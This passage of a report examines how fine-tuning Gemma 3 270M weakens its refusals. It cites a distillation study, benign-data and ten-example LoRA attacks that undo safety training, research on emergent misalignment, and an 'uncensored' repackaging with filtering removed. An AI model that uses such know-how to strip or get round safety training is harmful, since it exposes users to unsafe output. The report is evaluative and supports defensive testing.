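The software then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for the next batch of examples. If the examples pair customer messages with labels, the sum covers only those labels. The examples contain no harmful requests, so the loss doesn't depend on whether the model would still refuse one. Training can therefore weaken refusals while it improves the labels. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses an older skill while learning a new one. This doesn't always happen, since the new task may mostly change parameters that refusals hardly depend on.

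Many developers use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to reduce the computation needed for fine-tuning. It freezes each original matrix of parameters, W₀, and trains a small addition, so the model computes with W = W₀ + BA, where A and B have far fewer entries than W₀. The model's behaviour can still change, because its answers depend on the sum. For the 270M, Lacombe and Kenealy direct developers to a guide on full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter.

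The pretrained (PT) checkpoint has no refusal training, so a developer who starts from it will get reliable refusals only by including refusals in the new training data.

### Experiments on other models

The most detailed evidence on a Gemma model comes from an attempt to make models safer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then fine-tuned three smaller models on those answers with LoRA. This is response-based distillation, in which the student sees only the teacher's finished text. (Google's distillation for Gemma 3 used the teacher's probabilities.)

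The test set was MultiJail, a separate collection of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages. GPT-4o labeled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | Average of repeat runs | After tuning on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
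| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | Rise not significant | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 |

For Gemma, that means unsafe answers rose from about 160 to about 680. GPT-4o was a little stricter than human judges, marking 150 of 300 sampled answers unsafe where people marked 136, but it judged the models both before and after tuning, so its strictness can't explain a fourfold rise. LoRA wasn't the cause either, since full fine-tuning raised Gemma's share of unsafe answers to 19.8%.

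The teacher's answers seem to be part of the explanation. About a third were "boundary" cases, safe answers that still engaged with a harmful subject, for instance by steering an unsafe role-play in a safer direction. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started, but Gemma's unsafe rate still more than doubled. Zhang and colleagues also blame forgetting, and all three models did get worse at school mathematics (Gemma fell from 60.6% to 53.0%).

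Before tuning, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were invalid. Tuning made its Swahili more coherent, and it gave fewer invalid answers but more unsafe ones. This matters for very small models because the main reason to trust the 270M with dangerous subjects is that it has too little knowledge to help. Fine-tuning can weaken that protection too, at least in the subject or language a developer trains it on.

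Zhang and colleagues didn't test the 270M, and there may be no published test of how fine-tuning affects its refusals. Their results don't support an estimate for it, because they show no clear trend with model size. Gemma 3 12B's unsafe rate rose by 6.8 percentage points, Llama 2 13B's by 8.4 and Qwen3 14B's by 0.9. Zhang and colleagues suspect that model family matters more than size, which is plausible, though they tested only two Gemma models, from different generations.

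Their training data also contained many harmful prompts, unlike most developers' data. But ordinary data can make a model less safe too. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B became more likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, on code, or on judging the sentiment of film reviews. Sentiment analysis is the first use Google suggests for the 270M.

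A few harmful examples can do much more damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after LoRA training with only ten, attacks on Gemma 2 2B succeeded more than 70% of the time on three sets of adversarial prompts, and the model refused less than 30% of the time. The paper proposes a rival to standard LoRA, so there was some incentive to show standard LoRA at its worst, but the effect is very large. Ten harmful examples could easily go unnoticed in a dataset built from customer conversations.

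The 270M is unlikely to develop emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters, and found it weaker in smaller models. Stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the gain on the task. Stopping early may not preserve refusals, however, because Zhang and colleagues saw similar damage to them with anywhere from one to five passes through their data.

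### What Google asks of developers

In the card, Google asks developers in general terms to monitor for bias, add suitable safeguards and follow its Prohibited Use Policy. It refers them to its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit for guidance. On Hugging Face, Google DeepMind requires users to accept a licence before downloading the model, but they get access immediately, so presumably nobody reviews what they plan to do with it.

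The card includes no test for developers to run after fine-tuning and no policy violation rate above which they shouldn't release a model. They also can't repeat Google's tests and compare results, because Google publishes neither the prompts nor its models' violation rate.

A developer can copy the design of the distillation experiment by giving the IT checkpoint the same harmful prompts before and after tuning, in the languages the product will use, and having the same judge mark both sets of answers. Counting incoherent answers separately helps, because a model that writes nonsense will otherwise look safe. The comparison measures the damage but doesn't set a standard for how much is acceptable.

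### A message sorter and a story writer

How much this matters depends on what the tuned model can output. Suppose a shop tunes the 270M to sort customer messages into "billing", "delivery", "returns" and "other". If the shop's software picks the most probable of the four labels and ignores all other text, the model can't insult a customer or explain how to commit fraud, so it no longer needs to refuse anything. But the software has to enforce this restriction, because a model that has only been trained to answer with a label will usually do so but might respond to a strange message with something else.

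The main remaining risk is a wrong label. A complaint about a dangerous product could sit for days under "other". Mistakes may also disproportionately affect customers who write in dialect or a second language. Some customers will learn which words get them to the front of the queue.

The *Gemma-3-270M Threat Classifier*, a user's fine-tune that labels prompts safe or unsafe, shows how such errors can add up. Its owner reports 83.6% accuracy, 82.3% precision (the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe) and 88.8% recall (the share of unsafe prompts that were flagged). If precision and recall were calculated for the "unsafe" class, these figures imply that about 54% of the test prompts were unsafe and that the model wrongly flagged about 22% of the safe ones. At the same error rates, if only 100 of 10,000 messages were unsafe, the model would catch about 89 of them and wrongly flag about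 2,200 safe ones. A developer might accept that for a first check before human review, but not for blocking customers automatically.

A model tuned to write children's stories has the same problems with bias as the sorter, plus the risks of open-ended text. Training on gentle stories should make gentle stories more likely, so fine-tuning may well improve safety for ordinary prompts. Problems arise with prompts unlike the training examples, such as when a child asks for something gory or types that someone at school is hurting them. The model should decline the first request and suggest talking to a trusted adult in response to the second, but training on stories doesn't teach it to do either, so it may just write a story in both cases.

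The developer could let children choose characters and settings from a menu instead of typing freely, and run each story through a separate filter before showing it. Google's claim about policy violations would be of little use in either project, because it is unnecessary for the sorter, and assessing the story writer requires evidence about the tuned model.

### FunctionGemma

Google fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M to make FunctionGemma, and it tells developers to fine-tune that model further for their own commands. In a demonstration, Google trained FunctionGemma on a dataset of phone commands, and the model's accuracy on those commands rose from 58% to 85%. Google does not report safety figures from before and after fine-tuning.

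The card's capability scores are more useful for judging the risks. FunctionGemma scored 73.7 on a test of whether it avoids calling a function when none of the available ones fits the request, so it apparently called one anyway about a quarter of the time. Even after the extra training, it got roughly one phone command in seven wrong. For a model that can create calendar events or change a phone's settings, mistaken actions are a more likely problem than hate speech, and Google doesn't discuss them in its safety section.

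One user has tuned FunctionGemma to moderate content. According to the card for *sentry 270m moderation v3*, the model returns a single command with a category, a severity and an action, and the system passes uncertain cases to a larger model. That seems a sensible use of such a small model. The owner also warns against running it in fp16, a common compact number format, because some of the model's internal values are too large for it. So developers should test the model in the format they will use, even if they haven't retrained it.

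### Copied cards

Some people who publish altered versions of the 270M model paste Google's card below their own notes. The repositories described here are examples and don't show how common the practice is.

Sweelol AI's *gemma3-270m-pruned-baseline-50pc* is the PT checkpoint with the smallest half of its weights removed. The owner warns that the model has had no specific safety training and shouldn't go into production without further tuning. The owner then reproduces Google's text, credited to Google DeepMind, including its claims about filtering out child sexual abuse material and personal information. The copy ends at the benchmark tables, just before the safety section, so it leaves out the claim of minimal policy violations.

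Even this partial copy can mislead. On HellaSwag, where guessing earns 25%, Sweelol AI measured 43.5% for the original model and 29.5% for the pruned one, so pruning removed about three-quarters of the model's margin over guessing. Google's score of 40.9 for the intact model appears further down the same page. The owner also lists the licence as Apache-2.0, a standard open-source licence, but the copied text links to Google's own terms. A developer who reads only the top of the page might not learn that Google has a list of prohibited uses.

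Sweelol AI's *finetuned-pruned-gemma3-270m-dolly* is fine-tuned as well as pruned. Its card again includes Google's description of the training data but not the safety results. Google's filtering claims don't cover the instruction data that Sweelol AI used for fine-tuning. The owner compares seven versions of the model on knowledge and common sense, but not on safety. These models seem to have few users. Sweelol AI's *Google Gemma-3-270m model variants on different fine-tuning* lists six, each with a single-digit number beside it that is probably its download count.

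Other cards contain much less. One user's repository, which names the IT checkpoint as its base model, has a card with only Google's heading, links to the model page and terms, and a line naming Google DeepMind as the author. It doesn't explain what the user changed. The opening of cike-dev's *Model Card for GemmaToxicity*, generated by training software, at least identifies the model as a fine-tune, but doesn't make clear whether the model detects toxic text or writes it.

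Google DeepMind's card also accompanies some converted copies, such as the LiteRT community's repackaging of the IT checkpoint for phones. At least one user, pixasocial, has deliberately removed safety behaviour. Pixasocial advertises reduced filtering in *Uncensored-Q-270M* while presenting Google's benchmark scores as "inherited" and linking to Google's safety policies.
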